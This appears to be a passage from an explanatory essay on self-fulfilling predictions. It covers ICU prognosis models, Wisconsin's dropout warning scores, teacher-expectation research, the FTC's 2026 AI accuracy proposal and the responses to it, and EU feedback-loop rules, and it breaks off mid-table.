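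With more than two kinds of patients, it may not even show that. Suppose a forecast of 50% survival applies to equal numbers of two kinds of patients, and stopping treatment raises survival to 60% for one kind and lowers it to 40% for the other. Average survival is still 50%, so the forecast remains calibrated even though some patients die who would have lived with treatment.

Retraining makes the harm harder to see. If the hospital fits the model to its new records, the 30 extra deaths become part of the baseline and the forecasts become 70% and 20%. Both forecasts are calibrated and stable, like the 20% forecast in the loan example.

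Such a forecast can also stay the same after treatment improves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose chance of survival its model puts below 10%, including certain stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives it.

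### Testing a forecast that doctors act on

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend predicting the outcome under each treatment, as Khosrowi and van Basshuysen do for sentencing. The radiotherapy model would predict 70% survival with or without treatment for slow-growing tumours, and 50% with treatment or 20% without it for fast-growing ones. Doctors who saw those predictions would have no reason to choose the hospital's policy. To estimate these survival rates, researchers need either large trials that recorded the relevant patient characteristics, or ordinary records in which they can account for every reason doctors treated some patients and not others.

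After cardiac arrest, a patient who depends on life support will die without it. Predicting what would happen if treatment continued is harder, and data on that are scarcest for the patients whom doctors consider hopeless. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests that a model that learns from its own decisions should give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That may help if some patients with poor forecasts stay on treatment, but otherwise the data will not show how such patients fare when treatment continues.

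Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best way to test whether a model helps patients is to choose at random which doctors can use it, then compare their patients' outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would show 110 deaths per 200 patients with the model and 80 without it. Comparing a hospital before and after it adopts a model is less reliable, because other things change at the same time. The guidance they reviewed from American and European drug regulators mostly recommends monitoring how well a model predicts, which would miss the harm.

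Even an accurate forecast may do harm, so until someone runs a randomised trial, nobody knows whether patients are worse off with the forecast or without it. The objection that a trial denies some patients the benefit of a forecast therefore assumes a benefit that has not been shown. A coma trial that counted only deaths could favour the wrong policy, because doctors who withdraw life support less often will have more survivors, including some patients left in a condition they would have refused.

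Another option is a hold-out group, in which doctors make decisions without seeing the forecast. King and Mertens note that such groups can reveal self-fulfilling predictions, but that people often need to act before a proper study can be organised. Mertens and colleagues want researchers to hide the results of new coma tests from the treating doctors whenever that is compatible with good care. In one review they cite, only 9 of 73 studies reported doing so. Sometimes doctors need to see the results, because the brain-wave recordings used for prognosis can also reveal treatable seizures. If a doctor asks for the results, Mertens and colleagues say that researchers should share them and exclude the patient from the data. This is fair to the patient, but it may leave the study with the easier cases.

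Hiding a new test's results from doctors also doesn't help if they withdraw life support because of an old test. The only direct way to find out whether a poor prognosis is right is to continue treatment. Mertens and colleagues regard this as arguably harmful and, at worst, inhumane, since it risks producing the outcome that the patient and family most wanted to avoid. It would be hard to justify continuing treatment against their wishes just to check a test.

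Waiting a few more days is easier to justify. Under the protocol for the TEMP-CARE trial, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025), doctors can't withdraw life support on the presumption of a poor outcome until a formal assessment, at least 72 hours after the patient joins the trial. The doctor who makes the assessment doesn't know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice about withdrawal. With a rule like this, researchers would find mistaken prognoses for patients who wake on the third day, but not for those who would have woken in the third week. To study the later group, they have to rely on families and hospitals that choose to continue treatment for their own reasons, much as bail researchers rely on lenient judges. They can also examine the brain after death to see whether the damage was as bad as the tests suggested.

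## Schools: predictions that changed little

When doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, the patient dies. A forecast that a thirteen-year-old will drop out of high school has much less effect on what happens. Someone has to read it and offer help that works, and other things can change over the student's next four years. Schools therefore offer useful evidence on whether a prediction can be widely used and still barely change the outcome it predicts.

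### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023 Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS, which scored middle school students from 0 to 100. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 means that 60% of similar students in earlier years graduated within four years of entering high school. A low score therefore means a high risk of not graduating on time. The models used more than 40 facts about each student and school, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, race and family income.

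The state wanted its predictions to help prevent the bad outcomes they forecast. Counsellors were supposed to look first at new high school students labelled "high risk" and help them graduate.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth graders with their later outcomes. About 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labeled high risk. The AUC, the ranking measure from the radiotherapy example, was 0.80.

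The system ranked students fairly well, but its scores were miscalibrated and too pessimistic, especially about white students. White students with scores of around 35 graduated 80% of the time, as did non-white students with scores of around 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have put white students ahead of non-white students with the same risk of not graduating.

The model was probably just miscalibrated. Successful warnings could also make its forecasts look too pessimistic, because students who get help would beat them. But to explain the white students' figures, the help would have had to raise their graduation rate by 45 percentage points, far more than the study found near the cut-off for a high-risk label.

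### Just above and just below the line

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the label's effect from the way the state assigned it. DEWS added a margin of error, usually about 3 points, to each student's score and labeled the student high-risk if the total was below 78.5. Two students with scores of 75.4 and 75.6 are practically the same, but with a 3-point margin only the first gets the label. If the label leads to help that works, students just below the cutoff should graduate at a higher rate than those just above it.

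This method is called a regression discontinuity design. The researchers fitted one straight line to the graduation rates just below the cut-off and another to those just above it, then measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. They included only districts that logged in to see the scores at least once a year. Students on either side of the cut-off had similar attendance and backgrounds, and there was no sign that anyone had altered scores to move students across it.

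| Change of label | Distance from cut-off | Students | Effect on graduation, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 | −4 to +15.5 |
| Moderate to high | 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Moderate to high | 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to +7.3 |
| Low to moderate | 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |

The main estimate is in the second row. It is compatible with no effect, and also with an effect of 11 points, which would be a very good result for a label. The study therefore doesn't prove that the warnings did nothing. Reliably detecting a true effect of 2.4 points would take about sixteen times as many students that close to the cut-off, or about 65 years' worth of eighth graders.

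Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the scores had changed what happened to students. If they had, a new model given both the old scores and the student data behind them should predict graduation better than one given only the data. The AUC was 0.863 with the old scores and 0.862 without. This test is weaker than it looks, because the data almost determine the score, so the scores added little independent variation for the model to use.

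Even an effect of 4.8 points would hardly have changed the state's base rate. About 11% of students got the high-risk label, so if it had raised their graduation rate by 4.8 points, the overall rate of around 90% would have been about half a point lower without it. In 2019–20, over 94% of white students and 75% of Black students graduated on time, a gap of about 19 points. If every Black student and no white student had received the label, the gap would have been about 24 points without that effect, so most of the gap would exist with or without the label.

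Some former students worried that the label did harm. Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, told The Markup, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them" (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). The estimates can't exclude a small harm, but they make a fall in the graduation rate of much more than two percentage points unlikely, at least for students near the cut-off.

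*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did in response. The lack of guidance may be one reason for the weak effect. If two schools gave the same label and one arranged tutoring while the other did nothing, the data would show only an average of the two.

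Experiments elsewhere have also found modest effects. Faria and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt an early warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that the system led to a small fall in chronic absence after a year and had no effect on the other outcomes, while *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that it also reduced course failure. A year was too short to show whether more students graduated.

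The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023 while it considered what schools needed. On-time graduation reached 92% in 2024–25, the highest rate since the state began using its current measure in 2009–10, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. This rate does not show how students do without DEWS, because those who graduated on time in 2025 started high school in 2021 and had passed through the scored grades before the state withdrew the scores.

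### What the school alone predicts

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per student and local incomes. The second model therefore gave every student in the same school environment the same forecast.

Among the 11% of students rated most at risk by a model that used facts about individual students, 61% graduated on time. The figure was 68% for a model that did not use those facts. The researchers argue that this difference doesn't matter for deciding whom to help. If help raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 points, unless that chance is already close to 100%, it will produce the same number of extra graduates in either group.

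That conclusion assumes that help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students per grade, so each model would pick out about 7,150. Adding 5 points would give roughly 360 more graduates with either model. If help instead rescued one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate (an invented figure), the individual model would give about 350 more graduates and the school model about 290. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the school model's students might respond better to help because they have higher attendance and test scores, but nobody has tested this. The Markup (2023) reports that Perdomo said school or district data give equally reliable predictions, which slightly overstates what the 61% and 68% figures support.

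School-level targeting also misses struggling students in successful districts. But it lets the state respond with measures that no one would infer from an individual student's score, such as smaller classes or better buildings.

The school model works because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by race and income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. More than two-thirds of the students in those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. The model was well calibrated for non-white students, although it was not given any individual student's race. The researchers warn against assuming that the same would hold in a city like New York.

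All this suggests that the graduation gap has a lot to do with where students live and go to school, and little to do with DEWS. The gap could still depend on people's predictions, including those of teachers in these schools.

### The Pygmalion experiment

In 1968 the psychologists Rosenthal and Jacobson reported an experiment on whether teachers' expectations come true. They gave pupils a disguised IQ test and told teachers that about 20% of the pupils were likely to spurt ahead that year (Learning Spy, *20 psychological principles for teachers #11 Expectations*). The researchers had picked those children at random. When they tested everyone again, the chosen children had gained more IQ points than their classmates, especially in the early grades. The study became known as Pygmalion, after the sculptor in Greek myth whose statue came to life.

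Random selection makes this a cleaner design than anything available in Wisconsin, because the forecasts could be accurate only by chance or by changing the children. The weak point was the measurement. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) lists five bloomers whose IQ scores went from 17 to 110, 18 to 122, 133 to 202, 111 to 208 and 113 to 211. A child with a true IQ of 17 would be profoundly disabled and would not score above average a few months later. The five gains total 461 points, which alone would add nearly 8 points to the average gain in a hypothetical group of 60 bloomers.

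Without those five children, the difference between the bloomers and the others disappears. This is a rough check, since dropping the biggest gains from only one group will always shrink its lead. But a result that depends on five impossible scores is weak evidence about IQ. In *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, a chapter of his 2012 book, Jussim concludes that it is almost impossible to say what the study showed, and that its effects were weak even if taken at face value.

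Attempts to repeat Rosenthal's experiment gave mixed results. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) describes a 1969 attempt by Rosenthal and Evans, at a school in another part of the country, which found no benefit for the randomly chosen pupils. By 1978 Rosenthal and Rubin had collected 345 studies of expectations in classrooms, workplaces and laboratories. About 115 of these found a self-fulfilling prophecy, compared with the 17 or so that would be expected by chance if expectations never had any effect. Critics thought the effect was unreliable because only about a third of the studies had found it. The average effect across all 345 studies was equivalent to a correlation of 0.30.

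### Mostly accurate teachers

In these experiments, researchers deceived the teachers. Teachers ordinarily base their expectations mainly on earlier grades and test results, so later researchers measured those expectations at the start of a school year and the pupils' achievement at the end. They adjusted for earlier achievement and background, and often for motivation, to separate the effects of the expectations from their accuracy.

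Jussim puts the typical self-fulfilling effect in such studies at 0.1 to 0.2. If a teacher's expectation is one standard deviation higher than the pupil's record suggests, the pupil ends the year 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher than they otherwise would. That is quite a large mistake by the teacher, and it would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and the 58th.

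He also estimates that accuracy accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the connection between teachers' expectations and later achievement, and self-fulfilling effects account for the rest. For example, if expectations correlate at 0.6 with year-end test scores, and an effect of 0.2 remains after adjusting for what was already true of the pupils, then a third of the connection is self-fulfilling and two-thirds is accurate prediction.

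This split depends partly on when a study begins. Suppose last year's teacher expected too little of a boy and he fell behind. This year's teacher will be right to expect less of him, and in a study that begins this year, her forecast will count as accurate. The error can also go the other way if a teacher knows something the researchers did not measure, such as that a girl has started reading at home. Some of the teacher's accuracy will then look like a self-fulfilling prophecy.

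Teachers' expectations predict grades more strongly than they predict standardised test scores. Accuracy explains only about half of the connection with grades, probably because teachers mark the same work more generously when they expect it to be good. This recording effect changes the grade without the pupil having learned more.

Some groups also showed larger effects than the averages. Jussim writes that some of the largest self-fulfilling effects ever found were among African American students, students from poorer families and students with a history of low achievement. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, say more cautiously that powerful effects may occur among stigmatised groups.

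A larger effect of teachers' expectations doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Jussim thinks the best evidence shows that high expectations help more than low ones hurt, so stigmatised students could gain the most from a teacher who overrates them. He also finds that teachers' expectations mostly do not differ by race or class once researchers account for achievement. Diagnostic labels such as "learning disabled" worry him more, because they carry scientific authority and are often wrong.

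### Replies to Jussim

Jussim argues more broadly that social beliefs match reality mainly because they reflect it. In his *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015), he calls self-fulfilling prophecies real and occasionally powerful, but on average "weak, fragile, and fleeting". He extends his argument from teachers' expectations to stereotypes, which he considers moderately to highly accurate.

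The journal published sixteen commentaries with it. By his own count in *Accuracy, bias, self-fulfilling prophecies, and scientific self-correction* (2017), most commentators agreed with his main conclusions, two strongly disagreed that stereotypes are accurate, and several doubted that his arguments applied outside the settings he had reviewed.

In *Choosing the right level of analysis*, Tappin, McKay and Abrams (2017) call his conclusion about stereotypes premature and "overly reductionist". They argue that stereotypes shape society through collective action, which a study of one person's effect on another can miss. For example, one of Loury's taxi drivers barely affects who hails taxis, but all of them together affect it a great deal. Classroom studies compare pupils whose teachers expect different things of them, so they would not detect the effect of a belief that every teacher shares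 and that has already shaped how a district funds its schools.

Others objected to the effect sizes, which depend partly on how researchers design a study and shrink when the measures are unreliable. If a questionnaire measures teachers' expectations with a reliability of 0.7 and a test measures achievement with a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.20 will appear as 0.16. Correcting for unreliability makes the effects somewhat larger, but it also raises the correlations that Jussim uses as evidence of accuracy.

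### Effects that add up and effects that fade

A small effect can matter a great deal if it happens every year and the results last. Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* describes feedback loops in which pupils lower their expectations to match their teachers', or teachers give their time to other pupils. In both cases, pupils' results converge on what their teachers expected.

Suppose teachers expect half a standard deviation less of a girl than her record justifies, and the effect of expectations is 0.2. She then loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations a year. Write k for the share of last year's loss that remains a year later. If each new teacher makes the same mistake, her total loss after n years is

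0.1 × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹).

The table shows the result after twelve years of school for a girl who would otherwise have been at the 50th percentile. The numbers are invented except for the 0.2, the top of Jussim's range.

| Share of the loss that lasts each year | Loss if every teacher underrates her | Her percentile | Loss if only the first teacher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.20 | 12th | 0.10 |
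| 90% | 0.72 | 24th | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 42nd | less than 0.001 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 46th | 0 |

The same yearly effect could therefore ruin her schooling or leave her close to average. If half the loss fades each year, the total cannot exceed 0.2, however long she stays at school.

To reach the top row, she would also need every teacher to be wrong in the same direction. If the mistakes were random, with one teacher overrating her by half a standard deviation and the next underrating her by as much, they would mostly cancel out. Even with no fading, her gain or loss after twelve years would typically be about 0.35. A stereotype that most teachers share is therefore more dangerous than more numerous but unrelated mistakes.

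The evidence Jussim and Harber review suggests that classroom effects do not accumulate greatly over time or from one teacher to the next, and may be more likely to fade. This supports the lower rows of the table, at least for the average pupil. It is weaker evidence about stigmatised students, for whom the yearly effect may be larger.

Psychologists disagree about how much small effects matter. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* argues that a correlation of only 0.05 explains very little about a single event but could have consequences "in the not-very-long run". *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* replies that anyone who calls a small effect important should give readers evidence, or at least a falsifiable argument. For teacher expectations, such an argument would require knowing k. Graduation is different because it usually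 happens once, and if a warning in Wisconsin did get a student through high school, the student would keep the diploma.

### From an effect to its size

The Pygmalion debate began over whether teachers' expectations affect pupils at all, and researchers now largely agree that they do. But knowing this does little to explain why two groups of pupils differ. Suppose one group's achievement is a full standard deviation below another's, and teachers' expectations differ by the same amount. If the effect of expectations is 0.15 for both groups, giving both the same expectations would reduce the gap to 0.85 standard deviations after a year. If the effect were 0.5, the gap would shrink to 0.5. Both cases involve a self-fulfilling prophecy, but in the first, most of the gap has some other source.

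Researchers therefore have to measure case by case whether, and how strongly, a base rate depends on predictions. Pygmalion does not establish that teachers created an achievement gap, and the small average effect in classrooms is no reason to dismiss the results from French supermarkets, where minority cashiers ranked far higher on days with unbiased managers.

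## Law: the dispute over "suppression of accuracy"

In the United States, the claim that fairness norms make people deny facts has become a legal argument about AI. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he claimed that some state laws make AI companies alter truthful outputs. His example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might "force AI models to produce false results". In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, proposed treating some secret attempts to comply with such laws as deception.

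### The executive order and Colorado's two acts

Trump had first tried to get Congress to stop the states. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules from a bill, and that an attempt to put the ban into a defence bill also failed. In the order, Trump set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. He also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC published its draft on 1 July 2026, more than three months late.

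Colorado enacted its first AI act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the act applied to AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" in fields such as employment and lending. Companies had a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Those using the systems also had to assess their impact, notify people before such a decision and explain it afterwards. Moriarty points out that the act did not expressly require anyone to build ideological bias into a model.

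The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and a federal lawsuit led to a pause in enforcement. In May 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189, a narrower act that mainly requires disclosure. According to Moriarty, the new act also makes existing civil rights laws the standard for judging bias. The FTC still objects because it thinks an AI company could be liable if a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way.

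### The FTC's argument

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, covers the main steps of the argument:

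1. AI companies have told users, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to do what users ask as accurately as technology and resources allow. Users therefore reasonably expect accuracy.
2. A company may deceive users if it steers a system towards some other goal that they did not ask for and would not expect. The FTC's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". Wanting to comply with a state law is no defence.
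3. Errors caused by technical limits, often called hallucinations, are not steering. A company could still break the law by misleading users about how often they happen.
4. A company can avoid deception by disclosing the system's goals. It must do this prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect, so a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough.
5. The FTC Act does not expressly override state law. But if a state law required a company to deceive its customers, it would conflict with Section 5, and the federal rule would prevail.

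Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) adds that companies could still block content the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect, and limit outputs to prevent cyberattacks.

The evidence for the first step is thin. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the FTC cited one developer's finding that, more than 90% of the time, users accept outputs without checking them. This suggests that people trust AI systems, but not that they expect a hiring tool to ignore discrimination law.

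The second step is more persuasive when a customer buys a forecast. Suppose 30% of applicants from one district would default on a loan, but a software company that fears a discrimination claim secretly lowers the forecast to 20%. The lender, which asked for an estimate of default, sets its prices for a 20% risk and loses money. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know about such hidden goals, although he thinks other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual approach.

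But the fourth step undermines the fifth. If disclosure prevents deception, the software company can comply with the state law and tell the lender how it changed the forecast. The two laws would conflict only if the state required the company to keep the change secret. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC could instead argue that state laws obstruct Section 5 by pressuring companies to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. That argument is weaker, because a law can give companies a reason to hide a change without requiring them to do so.

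The FTC voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and invited comments until 31 July (FTC press release, 2026). It does not seem to have issued a final statement by early October 2026. Even a final statement would have limited force, since policy statements are normally an agency's least binding form of guidance (BCLP, *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, 2026).

### An answer, a score and a decision

The FTC's main example of steering is a false answer to a factual question, but Colorado's acts are about decisions such as whether to hire someone. The Mondaq summary of the proposal groups "accurate predictions, recommendations, or decisions" together, although accuracy means something different for each. A lender might get all three of these outputs from an AI system (the numbers are invented):

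| | Example | What makes it accurate | What an anti-discrimination rule might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | "12% of last year's borrowers in this district defaulted." | It matches the bank's records. | Nothing, unless the rule forbids stating the figure |
| Risk score | "This applicant has a 20% chance of default." | Of the applicants with this score, 20% default. | Which facts the model uses, or how its errors fall on different groups |
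| Decision | "Offer the loan at 9% interest." | It may be profitable or lawful, but it can't be true or false. | Whether the bank lends, and at what price |

If a state forbids the bank to charge this applicant more because of where she lives, the bank doesn't have to change either the 12% or the 20%. The rule restricts how the bank uses these figures.

The risk score is the difficult case. A company that could be liable for its customers' decisions might change the score to make those decisions safer, as the FTC fears. Chatbots make the categories harder to separate, because a manager can ask one which of two applicants is better and then treat the written answer as a score or even a decision.

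Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in a joint comment that accuracy is a clearer idea for some systems than for others (*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future*, 2026). They find it easy to understand in medical diagnosis, where there are correct answers to check against. It is less clear when a system evaluates job applications. They think it makes no sense for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole, because many different responses to the same question can be good. But a single factual claim in a response can still be true or false, so their argument doesn't answer the FTC's example about history.

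### Replies from the states and civil liberties groups

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of nineteen other states and the District of Columbia asked the FTC to drop the proposal. They argue that AI models are not neutral to begin with, because developers choose the training data and repeatedly adjust the results. They also object to exempting hallucinations, because developers may eventually be able to prevent many of them, and those that remain would then result from design choices.

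Their central claim, which is often right, is that adjusting models to comply with anti-discrimination law does not reduce accuracy. They cite a genetic risk tool that is less accurate for non-white patients because its training data came mostly from white people, so better data would make it fairer and more accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also disputes that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

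The claim is too strong as a general rule, though. Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility result means that when base rates differ, a company that adjusts a calibrated score to give both groups equal error rates loses calibration in at least one of them. Whether an adjustment improves accuracy therefore depends on what was wrong with the original score.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) relies mainly on the distinction between speech and conduct. It argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what a chatbot will say, much as it protects an editor's choices. But refusing someone a job or a home is conduct, and the government has long been able to forbid discrimination in both. The ACLU cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a court allowed disparate-impact claims from a man rejected for over a hundred jobs by employers that used Workday's screening software.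 On this view, a ban on discriminatory hiring regulates conduct, so it doesn't restrict truthful speech.

The ACLU also points out that the FTC already enforces accuracy where it affects decisions. The agency took action against RealPage because its tenant screening tool sometimes made a factual error, linking prospective tenants to criminal records that weren't theirs.

EFF and its partners agree about speech and warn that a future commission could use the same power against answers about climate change or vaccines. They compare the proposal to a rule requiring newspapers to either convince a federal agency that they are accurate or print a prominent disclaimer. They would instead accept some factual disclosures, such as the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model. The FTC could reply that it targets misleading claims about a product, not the opinions in its output.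 This argument is strongest when a company has made a specific promise, and weaker when the FTC infers a promise of objectivity from how companies generally market AI.

Some critics share part of the FTC's concern. In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Purnell and Thierer agree that a patchwork of state laws could hinder national AI services. They cite a count of more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws, most of them in the states. But they want Congress to set a national framework and oppose what they call "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment* also objects to Colorado's new act, arguing that laws like it would force companies to add caveats, withhold some outputs or change how they train models.

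### The FTC's statement on disparate impact

In August 2026 the FTC issued a separate policy, the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, announcing that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims. These claims challenge a neutral-looking practice that burdens one protected group more than another without sufficient justification. The FTC had brought them under Section 5 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, but now thinks neither law authorises them. It still plans to act against intentional discrimination in lending.

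The agency also objects to disparate-impact liability itself. It argues that almost every policy affects some groups differently, so companies can protect themselves only by balancing their results by race, which is also discrimination. Unlike the proposal on accuracy, this policy includes a footnote stating that it does not pre-empt state law. States can therefore still enforce their own disparate-impact rules, but a company that secretly alters an AI system to comply with them might face a deception claim.

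The FTC quotes Justice Thomas's criticism that supporters of disparate impact assume a racial disparity at an institution "is a product of that institution", when the disparity may have outside causes. This is a fair warning. For example, Wisconsin's dropout scores had little measurable effect on graduation, so anyone who blamed them for the state's whole graduation gap would have been wrong.

But an institution can also help create a disparity that seems to come from outside it. The invented bank's borrowers default four times as often on its expensive loan as on its cheap one. If the bank gives the expensive loan to everyone in a mostly Black district, its prices burden Black borrowers more, even if nobody at the bank intended that.

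In a disparate-impact case, the bank could defend its prices with accurate default figures. The borrowers could reply that another pricing policy would serve the bank as well and do less harm. A case that depended on intent would probably fail before the court reached that question. Even in a disparate-impact case, the bank's records alone might not be enough to prove the borrowers' claim. They would need evidence from a pricing experiment like Karlan and Zinman's in South Africa. Without it, a court could wrongly excuse or blame the bank because it couldn't tell whether the bank's prices had caused the defaults.

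### Outcomes that depend on earlier predictions

In these arguments, neither the FTC nor its critics consider that the outcome used to measure accuracy may depend on earlier predictions. The attorneys general want developers to correct biased data but don't discuss how using a model could bias later data. The FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from technical error, and a feedback loop doesn't clearly belong to either category.

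The ACLU comes closest, arguing that communities of colour are overrepresented in criminal records and that models trained on such data are likely to be inaccurate. That resembles the recording effect in Oakland, but the ACLU does not suggest that forecasts helped to produce the records. It also cites a LinkedIn algorithm that favoured male candidates because men looked for jobs more aggressively. If this brought men more replies and encouraged them to apply for more jobs, the algorithm would strengthen the pattern it had learned. The ACLU doesn't make that claim, so its example shows only a bias in the starting data.

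The omission matters for the FTC's own test. Suppose a company sells police a crime forecast that uses the filter Ensign and colleagues proposed, which discards some of the crimes officers discover in heavily patrolled areas. The filtered forecast may predict actual crime better but the department's records less well. An FTC lawyer who compared the forecast with those records might conclude that the company had suppressed accuracy, even if the department wanted to know where crime happens and the filter had made the forecast better for that purpose.

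A company that left out the filter might seem safer under the proposal, because it could describe its errors as a technical limitation. It could still mislead the department if it advertised a forecast of crime but sold a forecast of police records. In both cases, the FTC would have to decide what the customer reasonably expected the forecast to predict.

### Europe's rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in Article 15, "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". The article's fourth paragraph covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations (feedback loops)", and must address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

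High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants, score people's creditworthiness, evaluate students or assess a person's risk of offending. AI in some regulated products, including many medical devices, is also high-risk. The list does not specifically include forecasts of where crime will happen, so the rule may not cover software like PredPol's.

The rule would also miss some of the loops in medicine and lending. The hypothetical radiotherapy model's forecasts stay fixed, but they still lead to harm because doctors use them to stop treating patients who would benefit. In the first loan example, the bank's final forecast is calibrated, so a regulator who checked only for biased outputs could approve it.

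Article 10 covers the data used to develop high-risk systems. It partly fills the first gap because it also applies to systems that do not continue to learn. Developers must examine their data for possible biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This would apply to a bank that trained a new model on the results of its old forecasts. Neither article prescribes a method, so a developer would still have to work out how much of the default rate resulted from the bank's prices.

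These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for those in regulated products. An amendment to the act took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Regulators therefore have more than a year to decide whether a model that a bank retrains once a year "continues to learn".

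## What "accurate" means when predictions change outcomes

A rule that requires accurate predictions, such as the FTC's proposal, has to specify what the predictions should match. That is easy for a rain forecast, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. But when people act on a forecast and change the outcome, there are at least five things it could match, and it may match some but not others.

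### Five standards

Suppose a court wants to forecast how many defendants of a certain type will commit an offence within two years of their bail hearing (the numbers are invented). If the court releases them, 40% offend. If it detains them until trial, 55% do, because some lose their jobs or homes. Before the court had a risk score, it detained a third of these defendants, so 45% offended overall. Police caught two-thirds of the offenders, so the recorded rate was 30%. Now that judges see the score, they detain two-thirds, and 50% offend.

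| Standard | What the forecast must match | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Recorded outcomes in the data behind the forecast | 30% |
| Events | Actual outcomes in the same cases, recorded or not | 45% |
| In use | Actual outcomes once people act on the forecast | 50% |
| Without the forecast | What would have happened if nobody had used it | 45% |
| Every action | The outcome under each available decision | 40% if released, 55% if detained |

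Two of the answers are 45% only because the court's data come from before it had the score. If the court retrained the score on newer data, the events figure would become 50%, while the figure without the forecast would stay at 45%.

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. In this example, the correct private forecast is 45% and the correct public forecast is 50%.

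Someone who knows the offending rate under each action can calculate the overall rate under any policy. If the court detained half of these defendants, for example, 47.5% would offend. But knowing only that 50% offended isn't enough to calculate the 40% and the 55%.

### The cases compared

The next table applies the five standards to forecasts from earlier sections. Only the Wisconsin row describes a real forecast. The others are worked examples, so they show what can happen but not how often.

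| Forecast | Effect | Records | Events | In use | Without the forecast | Every action |
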